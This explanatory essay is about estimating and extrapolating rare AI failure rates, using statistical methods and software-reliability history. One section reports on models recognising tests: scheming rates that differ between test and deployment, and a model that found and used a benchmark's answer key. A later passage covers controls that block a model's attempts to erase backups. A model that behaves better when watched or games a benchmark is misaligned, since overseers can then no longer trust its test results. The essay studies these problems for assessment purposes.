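In conservative Bayesian inference, a later method from software reliability, the assessor states one or two beliefs they can defend instead of a complete prior distribution. The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs but least supports the desired conclusion.

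For example, an assessor wants to claim that a run's failure rate is at most 0.1%. Before the test, they are willing to say only that there is a probability c that the rate is at most 0.01%. The least favourable prior puts all of c at exactly 0.01%, because a clean test is less likely at that rate than at any lower one. It puts the remaining probability just above 0.1%, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as possible. After n passes, the probability that the claim is true is at least

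c(0.9999)ⁿ / (c(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − c)(0.999)ⁿ).

| Probability before the test that the rate is at most 0.01% | After 300 passes | After 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 62% |
| 50% | 57% | 94% |
| 90% | 92% | 99% |

A 10% prior probability that the claim is true rises only to about 13% after 300 passes, so a short test adds little to a weak starting belief. Without a starting belief, the assessor has to allow for the least favourable prior, which puts all the probability on failure rates just above 0.1%, and no number of passes can then support the claim. The assessor might justify a starting belief with results from similar runs or earlier versions. The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent given the run's failure rate, and that future tasks resemble the tested ones.

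### Forecasting from the prompts that come closest to failing

A prompt that passes once may still fail on one attempt in a hundred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that the prompt produces a given failure. They forecast the largest elicitation probability among many more prompts than they tested.

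Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the worst 0.1% have at least 1%. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so the negative logarithm falls by a third when the group shrinks to a tenth of its size. If it keeps falling by a third each time, the worst prompt in 10,000 should fail about 5% of the time, the worst in 100,000 about 13% and the worst in a million about 26%.

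The method fits this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Extreme-value theory justifies the fit. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. To save computing time, in the main experiments they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence per substance. Using 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

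The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were much further off. The forecasts overall were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to practice, the team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

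Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate this assumption. Their method also requires the pattern among the tested prompts to continue among rarer ones. If one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none that fail, so every measured elicitation probability will be zero and there will be nothing to extrapolate. The largest simulated deployments had about a thousand times as many requests as the test, but a popular model receives far more than that.

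### Sampling where failures are likely

An assessor who knows roughly which tasks cause failures can use importance sampling to estimate the overall failure rate with fewer attempts. The assessor tests those tasks more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure on them a smaller weight to compensate.

Suppose 5% of tasks account for 82% of failures, and the overall failure rate is 0.1%. The assessor draws half the test from that 5%. These tasks are now ten times as common as in the pool, so each failure on them counts as 0.1. The other 95% of tasks make up only half the test, so each failure on them counts as 1.9. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, and ordinary sampling would need about 2.4 times as many episodes for the same precision. If the 5% accounted for 99% of failures, ordinary sampling would need about 8.5 times as many. Failures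 on the other 95% of tasks limit the improvement because each has a large weight.

Kim and colleagues find the risky tasks automatically. Their program samples problems, records the names and numbers in the ones the model gets wrong, and samples those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes in some ordinary sampling so that no failure gets an extreme weight.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, the method needed 156 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling, counting a majority vote over 16 answers as one attempt. This result was exceptional. With votes over four answers, the reduction on the same problem was only 1.06-fold. Most reductions were more than twofold, but only a few were more than tenfold. A user who receives single answers would see a different failure rate and probably benefit less from the method.

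The method needs observed failures. When a model had none in a million draws, Kim and colleagues could report only the zero-failure bound, 0.00053% at their stricter confidence level. They produced those draws by resampling 16 to 40 stored answers to each of about 100,000 problems, so the draws were not a million independent tests and the true bound should be higher.

To set the weights, the assessor must also know how often each kind of task will occur. Kim and colleagues assumed that every combination of names and numbers was equally likely. A company could use frequencies from its own records instead, but the result would be wrong if customers later sent more risky tasks.

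### Estimating failures that no sample contains

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several methods for doing this on a task that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced. The task is to estimate how often a particular token is a model's most likely next token when the input text is random. The true rates, which Wu and Hilton measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

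Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the input text. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input that produced the token and so returned an estimate of zero. That estimate is less useful than the result of a test with no failures, which at least gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

The other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. One of Wu and Hilton's methods splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs yield a million combinations. The method assumes the two parts are independent, and it tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

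Parulekar and Liu's own method splits one rare event into several more common ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, creates variations of them and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If it keeps one in ten in each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. Its estimates were closer to the true values on average but varied more from token to token.

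The better method depended on how the comparison scored errors. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. An assessor deciding whether to release a model might prefer that bias, but it would also cause false alarms.

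Wu and Hilton used a score that becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced that score with one that stays finite. Even the true probabilities are uncertain when they are very small, since an event with probability one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

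These methods remain far from use on deployed models. The largest model tested had four layers, and a failure meant outputting a single token, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or several actions. The activation methods can also count internal states that no text would produce. The experiments assume that each token of a future query is drawn independently from a known distribution, which is very different from how people write.

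## Carrying a test rate into deployment

A bound or interval for a shipped run applies to future use only if the tested and deployed episodes belong to one exchangeable sequence. This requires that the assessor know of no reason to expect failure to be more likely in next month's episodes than in the test. If the sequence is exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem implies that tested and deployed episodes have the same long-run failure rate.

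The assumption fails if users send different tasks, the developer picked the run for its score, the model behaves differently under test, or someone changes the system afterwards. Picking a run for its score makes the test rate too low, and so does good behaviour that appears only under test. Different tasks or a changed system can make the failure rate in deployment higher or lower than the test rate.

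### A different mix of tasks

An operational profile shows how often each kind of task and condition occurs in actual use. Suppose an assessor takes the run that the developer will ship and tests it on 3,000 fresh tasks of three types, and the run fails 30 of those tasks. Two companies plan to use the run for different work.

| Type of task | Tested | Failures | Failure rate | Share at company A | Share at company B |
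|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 1,800 | 9 | 0.5% | 90% | 20% |
| Editing files | 900 | 9 | 1% | 9% | 40% |
| Deleting files | 300 | 12 | 4% | 1% | 40% |

The test rate of 1% applies to neither company. The assessor reweights it by multiplying each type's failure rate by that type's share of the company's work and adding the results. Company A should expect a failure rate of 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 4%, or about 0.58%. Company B should expect 2.1%.

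Reweighting usually makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is 0.18 percentage points for the test mix but 0.47 points for company B, because the 300 deletion tasks contribute 92% of the variance in company B's estimate. Testing another 900 deletion tasks would reduce company B's standard error to 0.26 points.

Reweighting also can't estimate the failure rate on tasks that the test left out. If 5% of company B's requests were of a fourth, untested type, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

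Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues build this calculation into a model called HIP-LLM in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). The model groups types of task into domains, such as coding and reasoning. It treats the success rates within a domain as draws from one beta distribution, so results for one type of task also inform the estimates for others in that domain. It treats the domains as independent. It then averages the success rates, weighted by how often each type of task is used within its domain and then by how often each domain is used.

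"Imprecise" here means that the assessor uses a range of prior distributions instead of one, and so gets a range of estimates. For example, an assessor might treat earlier experience with deletion tasks as worth 100 episodes, but be unsure whether to count one failure among them or ten. Combined with 12 failures in 300 tests, this gives an estimated failure rate between 3.25% and 5.5%.

The team tested four models on coding and reading. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H. The team tried three mixes of the two tests, which imply the following failure rates.

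| Share of questions like RACE-H | GPT-4o fails | Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 51.7% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

The choice of model hardly matters to a user with the first mix but matters a great deal to one with the last. The middle mix reflects only the sizes of the two data sets, and the team says such stand-ins are unsuitable for real deployments. Their figures for GPT-4o also need care, because the paper's text ranks it above Claude Haiku 3.5 on RACE-H, while the table of scores gives Haiku 85.9%.

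### When reweighting is valid

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses exchangeability to give a guarantee about the next case. Suppose each episode gets a damage score, such as the number of files it wrongly changed. If 99 tested episodes and one deployed episode are exchangeable, the deployed one is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, ignoring ties. Its score therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th lowest test score.

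*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantee to a changed mix of inputs. If all 100 episodes are mixed together with no record of which one came from deployment, then under exchangeability each has a 1% chance of being that one. But Company B has deletion tasks four times as often as the test did and questions a third as often, so a deletion episode is 12 times as likely as a question to be the deployed one.

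The weighted method gives each tested episode the weight w(x), the frequency of its task x in use divided by its frequency in the test. It then finds the score below which 95% of the total weight lies, counting the deployed episode's own weight as if its score were infinite. The general condition is weighted exchangeability. Cases v₁ to vₙ satisfy it if their joint probability density has the form

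w₁(v₁) × w₂(v₂) × … × wₙ(vₙ) × g(v₁, …, vₙ),

where g stays the same however one reorders the cases. Ordinary exchangeability is the special case in which every weight is 1.

If the mix of tasks changes between the test and use, the guarantee has three requirements. A given task must have the same distribution of outcomes in use as in the test. Every kind of task that occurs in use must have had some chance of entering the test. The assessor must know the weights, at least up to a constant factor. A reweighted failure rate is unbiased under the same conditions.

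Weighting by type, as in the example, also requires the deployed tasks within each type to resemble the tested ones. If company B's deletion tasks involve larger and messier folders than the test did, the 4% rate does not apply to them.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Without a shift in the inputs, ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2% of the time. When the team deliberately changed the mix, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights restored it to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it had without a shift, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to about

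(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

For company B, this formula reduces 3,000 episodes to about 1,360.

An assessor who doesn't know the weights can estimate them without grading any deployed episodes. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the original inputs from the shifted ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being shifted, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

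The researchers got that result on inputs with five numerical features and a shift they had designed. Requests in ordinary language are much harder to weight. Test prompts often look unlike real ones, and a classifier that can easily separate them will produce extreme weights, so a few tested episodes will dominate the estimate. One of the team's classifiers sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input was shifted, which made that input's weight infinite, so they had to cap the classifier's probabilities at 99%.

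The method also assumes that test results do not influence the mix of tasks in use. A company violates this assumption if it reads the test report and stops giving the model deletion tasks. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses methods for such feedback, including feedback over several steps. *JAWS* (2022) points to work by Barber and colleagues that uses fixed weights when the data depart from exchangeability in an unknown way.

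### Choosing the best of ten runs

Picking the run to ship by its test results breaks exchangeability, and the resulting bias can be large. If ten runs each have a true failure rate of 1% and the assessor tests each on 300 episodes, the best run will have about 0.7 failures on average, an observed rate of 0.24%. That low rate is due to luck and will not carry over to new tasks.

Picking the run with the fewest test failures is still sensible when the runs' true failure rates differ. If five runs have a true failure rate of 0.5% and five have a rate of 1.5%, the chosen run is one of the better five about 94% of the time. Its true failure rate averages 0.56%, compared with 1% for a run chosen at random. But its observed rate averages only 0.09%, so the test understates its true failure rate by a factor of about six.

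A fresh test set removes this bias. The developer chose the run using only the first set of tasks, so a second random set is independent of that choice. The new episodes are therefore ordinary trials at the chosen run's true rate, and the usual formulas apply. The assessor should report the second result alone, because pooling it with the first would bring back part of the bias.

The repair works only once, because if the developer rejects a run that does badly on the second test and tries the next one, the second test becomes part of the selection. A run with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 fresh episodes without a failure. If all ten runs have that rate and the developer can test them in turn until one passes, the chance of finding one that passes is 40%. Outsiders therefore need to know how many runs took the final test, as well as the selected run's result.

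The same bias arises when a developer tries several system prompts or settings and reports the best score. A larger test reduces the bias, because luck affects the scores less, but does not remove it.

### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Reweighting assumes that a model behaves the same way on a given task wherever it meets it. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may not. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the evaluation differential for a given behaviour as

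ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in contexts like those of deployment.

In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test episodes, and a developer wants to claim that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, the deployed rate is 5% + 20% = 25%, and the claim is false.

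The numbers are hypothetical, and the differential could have the opposite sign. A test that puts a model under unusual pressure may provoke failures that ordinary users would hardly ever see, in which case the test rate is a safe upper bound on the deployment rate. Whatever the differential, one observed instance is enough to establish that the model can do something harmful.

#### Why a larger sample does not help

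A test of 400 episodes with a 5% failure rate has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. With 40,000 episodes, the margin is 0.2 points. Both intervals are centred on the test rate and fall far below the 25% deployment rate. Collecting more episodes reduces the sampling error but not the 20-point difference between the test and deployment rates.

The problem remains even if some of the episodes look like real use, as long as the assessor reports only the overall average. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always shows the behaviour in tests and never in deployment, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both average 50% on an equal mix of the two contexts, so an assessor can tell them apart only by using a separate rate for each context.

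Reweighting cannot correct a test rate for deployment if every tested episode looked like a test, because deployment contexts had no chance of entering the sample. This is true even if we treat the context as part of the task.

#### How often models recognise tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment. Much of the detailed evidence comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

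A model may represent a situation as a test without mentioning it, so its written output is an incomplete guide to test recognition. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic translated a model's internal activity into text and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in 16% of a test for destructive coding. The rate was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

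The measured rate of evaluation awareness, like a failure rate, depends on the unit of counting. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Clear signs of awareness appeared in under 8% of turns, and most of those were unspoken.

Recognising a test affects a model's failure rate only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model recognises 26% of test episodes as tests, behaves normally in the rest, and fails in 5% overall. If the recognised tasks are typical and the model never fails on them during testing, its failure rate in ordinary use is 5%/0.74, or 6.8%. If it would have failed on all of them in ordinary use, the rate could be as high as 31%. The recognition rate alone is not enough to narrow this range.

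The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. After training against scheming, a model acted covertly less often but also reasoned more about its situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. This is the best evidence that awareness of being tested can cause good behaviour.

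Other effects look smaller. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggested a second explanation, that the model spots misuse partly by wondering whether it is being tested, in which case it would be just as careful with real users. Anthropic also found concerning hints of test awareness in Opus 4.8, but these seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly.

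Even a striking incident may barely change an average. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key. After better checks found three more unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. That change of 0.24 percentage points could exceed the entire rate of a rare, serious failure.

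#### Comparing test and deployment contexts

The remedy is to measure both rates. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit in which the assessor presents the test tasks again to the same version of the model, in contexts built to resemble real use. The scoring must stay the same, or a shift in the judge would look like a shift in the model. The assessor then removes possible cues, such as benchmark-style formatting, one at a time to find out which ones affect the results.

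This kind of comparison needs few episodes when the failure rates in the two contexts differ greatly. If the true rates are 5% and 25%, 100 independent episodes in each context give a difference of about four standard errors. For failure rates near 0.1%, detecting even a tenfold difference would take thousands of episodes.

But the replayed tasks are still a test, and the model may recognise them too. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend using several versions of the deployment context, but they say some tasks exist only as tests, so nobody can build a convincing everyday version. For those tasks, they would leave the deployed rate undetermined instead of using the test rate.

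### Changes of version, prompt or tools

A deployed system rarely stays the same as the one the assessor tested. The developer may update the weights, rewrite the standing instructions or connect a new tool. Any of these changes could raise or lower the failure rate, and the assessor can't tell which from the old test.

To decide what to retest, the assessor needs to know what the original result covered. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that this was unclear to six outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included long-term memory, tools, guardrails and the scaffold, the software that lets a model act over many steps.

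The reviewers also questioned how long the argument stays valid. Under the approach described in Gemini's model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that models built before the next regular test do too. But developers are trying to improve some of the tested abilities because they make products more useful. The reviewers wanted the argument to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

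| What changed | What to retest | What earlier results are still worth |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every type of task that the claim covers | A starting estimate for the new weights |
| Standing prompt or settings | A sample of every type, under the new configuration | Evidence of failures that these weights can produce |
| Tools or permissions | Tasks that could involve the new tool, and a smaller sample of the rest | An estimate for work where the tool is unavailable |
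| A filter on final answers | Stored answers, passed through the new filter | The rate before filtering |
| Mix of users only | Types of task that the old test lacked | Failure rates by type, ready for reweighting |

A test rate is especially doubtful when deployment adds a new tool, because the tool makes new failures possible. If a model could not delete files during the test, 3,000 episodes without a wrongful deletion are no evidence about what it will do once it can. Memory raises a similar problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a fresh session, and they warn that their model does not fit agents whose earlier tasks influence later ones.

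Earlier results are rarely worthless, but someone has to judge how much to discount them. Suppose the old version passed 3,000 independent episodes without a failure and the new one has passed 300. These results can't determine the right discount, but the choice changes the 95% upper bound on the new version's failure rate. The bound is 0.09% if the update changed nothing relevant and all 3,300 episodes count, 0.5% if each old episode counts as a tenth of a new one, and 1.0% if the old results count for nothing.

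A record of past updates can help with that judgement, but its sample size is the number of updates. If 20 comparable updates in a row left the failure rate roughly unchanged, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful updates is still 14%. Testing each update on more episodes would make the record more accurate but would not increase the sample size.

Giving the old and new versions the same tasks makes it easier to see what an update did, because differences in task difficulty then affect both equally. The tasks that only one version fails show whether the update changed the failure rate, and whether it replaced one kind of failure with another even if the average stayed the same.

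### What monitoring can restore

People who favour monitoring reply that an assessor doesn't need to carry a test rate into deployment, since one can measure failures there directly. Suppose a company logs a million episodes in a month, picks 3,000 at random and finds 30 failures. The interval of about 0.7% to 1.4% is valid for that month by Neyman's argument, whatever mix of tasks the users sent and however the developer chose the run. The model also can't behave better just for the graded episodes, because it finished them before anyone picked them.

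This reply is strong for common failures that a grader can recognise from the log. To forecast next month's failure rate, the assessor still has to assume that next month will resemble this one, but can check that assumption regularly against the monthly samples. The samples also supply the operational profile needed to reweight older results.

Much of the data that companies and regulators collect after release is not a random sample of this kind. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use self-driving cars as their example in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US regulators collect crash reports, but these can include duplicates and unverified details, and they do not record how far the cars drove without crashing. A company with more cars on the road can report more crashes even if its cars are safer. California has also collected reports of disengagements in test driving, but companies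 tested on different roads, and the state later changed its reporting rules.

Complaints about a language model have the same weaknesses. If users report one failure in 20, there are 20 times as many failures as complaints. If a new button makes complaining easier, the apparent failure rate rises even though the model hasn't changed. Users also can't report failures they don't notice, such as plausible but wrong advice.

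Better data exist where someone records both failures and exposure, the number of opportunities for failure. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison depended on Waymo's own mileage records. Operators often hold the best data but also have an interest in the result, so Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

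Monitoring is more limited when a failure must not happen even once, because the first failure observed is already a disaster. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in safety for severe outcomes in self-driving takes hundreds of millions of miles. Releasing a model in stages reduces the damage from common failures but does not solve this problem. If a model completes 10,000 episodes without a disaster and the company then allows 100,000 more, the clean record is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate that would produce about 30 disasters in the next stage.

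A company can instead monitor deployment for attempts that a control blocks before they do harm. Suppose monitoring finds that a model tries to erase a backup once in 100,000 episodes, and a separate control blocks 99% of these attempts. The backup would then be erased about once in ten million episodes. The company can measure the rate of attempts in deployment with little harm as long as the control works. It has to estimate the 99% from staged attempts in a test, and that figure applies to real attempts only if the staged ones resemble them. Forecasting rare failures from the prompts that come closest to failing requires a similar assumption.

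## From one instance's rate to the risk from many

An accurate failure rate for deployment doesn't determine how many copies of a model will fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each copy handles one episode a day, and the average failure rate is 1%. The company should expect an average of ten failures a day. It could get about ten every day, or none on most days and occasionally a thousand, depending on what the copies have in common.

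### The same average with different risks

If the copies fail independently, the number of failures has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most days will have between 7 and 13 failures.

At the other extreme, one shared cause decides the outcome for every copy. For example, all the copies might consult the same online document, which on one day in a hundred contains an error that makes every copy fail. On any given day, there is then a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies fail and a 99% chance that none do.

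In a third case, the developer picks one of the ten invented runs at random and makes 1,000 copies of it. It has a 10% chance of picking the bad run, whose copies will produce about 90 failures a day in total. Copies of any other run will produce about one. The average over the possible choices is still ten, but the developer chooses only once, so the company will see either about 90 failures every day or about one.

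The developer could also train ten new runs and make 100 copies of each. The table assumes, as before, that a tenth of the recipe's runs fail in 9% of episodes and the rest in 0.11%.

| Where the 1,000 copies come from | Standard deviation of daily failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that fail independently | 3 | Over 99.9% | Almost zero |
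| Ten new runs, 100 copies of each | 9 | 89% | Under 0.1% |
| One run picked at random | 27 | 70% | 10% |
| Copies that one shared cause controls | 99 | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of failures is ten in every row, so the average rate is enough for budgeting when every failure costs the same to fix. But if the failures are wrongful deletions and staff can reverse fewer than 50 a day, copying a single run is far riskier than spreading the copies over ten runs.

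The ranking changes if a single failure is a disaster. Independent copies will almost certainly produce a failure on the first day, while the shared cause produces failures on only 1% of days. So an assessor needs to know how harm grows with the number of failures to say whether correlation between copies makes a deployment more dangerous.

### Why separately made programs fail together

Butler and Finelli examined N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among programs from separate teams. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why such programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

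They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input x. Later writers call it the difficulty of x. If we draw two programs at random and give both the input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and the failure of one does not change the probability for the other. Both therefore fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

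P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is what independence would predict. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so two randomly drawn programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. The calculation is the same as for two episodes that share a run, with inputs in place of runs.

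Suppose a fifth of programs fail on each of the hardest 5% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.2%, which is 20 times as often. When one program fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the other program has a 20% chance of failing too.

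A majority vote among three such programs fails on about 0.52% of inputs, roughly half the failure rate of a single program. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail on only 0.03% of inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they calculated results for distributions that seemed plausible to them. In one, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the rate below one in a billion, but under their distribution it takes 17. Adding programs can even do harm, because if 60% of programs fail on some input, a larger vote is more likely to get that input wrong.

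The average failure rate does not indicate how far programs depart from independence. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins, with tails representing failure, that land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely and both coins are always tossed under the same one, both land tails 26% of the time. This is close to the 25% that independence predicts because the failure rate, though high, varies little between the conditions.

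Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the argument from programs to other components whose failure probability varies with operating conditions. For language models, such a condition might be an unusual request that many users send on the same day.

### An experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the large test of independence that Butler and Finelli later cited. Nine students at one American university and 18 at another each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that screening would not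 remove the same faults from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, which is about ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

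Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a single program would fail on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37. If failures were independent, the majority would fail on about one, so assuming independence would understate its failure rate by a factor of more than 30. These are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

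Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail this way. Other programmers forgot that three points can lie on a straight line with the reference point in the middle. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

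#### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They objected that the programs were small and written by students as classwork, that the testing was inadequate, and that the process lacked the discipline N-version programming requires. In their own study, six teams using six programming languages produced 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

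Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections at length. They argued that the UCLA study counted identical faults, while independence concerns failures on the same input. In their own experiment, faults in unrelated parts of two programs sometimes caused both to fail on the same input. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to write different programs.

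Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent. In that study, a majority of three programs failed about 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single program. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would make joint failures rarer, but according to the reply, nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment.

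Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised another objection, about what should count as a failure. He argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if a majority of the programs make the same mistake, because programs that fail in different ways will disagree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe fallback. Their 1986 paper describes Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree, so a disagreement delays trains but doesn't cause a crash.

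### Choosing methods that fail differently

The formula from Eckhardt and Lee assumes that both programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If inputs have difficulty θ_A(x) for method A and θ_B(x) for method B, one program of each kind will both fail with probability

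E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. Suppose programs of each kind fail 20% of the time on 5% of inputs and never on the rest. If both kinds have trouble with the same inputs, both programs fail on 0.2% of inputs, as before. If the two sets share only a fifth of their inputs, the joint rate is 0.04%. If the sets do not overlap, the programs never fail together, which is better than the 0.01% that independence predicts.

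A different method can still be the wrong choice if its programs are poor. Suppose method B's programs fail 30% of the time on the inputs that are hard for A and 40% of the time on all others. The covariance is negative, but one A program and one B program fail together on 0.3% of inputs, more than the 0.2% for two A programs. Littlewood and Miller also found no simple rule for choosing methods when the system takes a majority of three.

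Littlewood, Popov and Strigini doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. An assessor needs evidence about which inputs are hard for each method, and so has to estimate the joint failure rate by testing the finished pair.

Changing only the seed adds little diversity among language models. If a defect comes from the recipe, every run fails on the inputs that trigger it, so θ is 1 for those inputs and a vote among runs gives the same wrong answer. A different base model or different training data might avoid the defect, unless the other developer also made the choice that caused it.

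### How far language models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from hundreds of models. For each pair, they took the multiple-choice questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Source of answers | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
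| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of those questions, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

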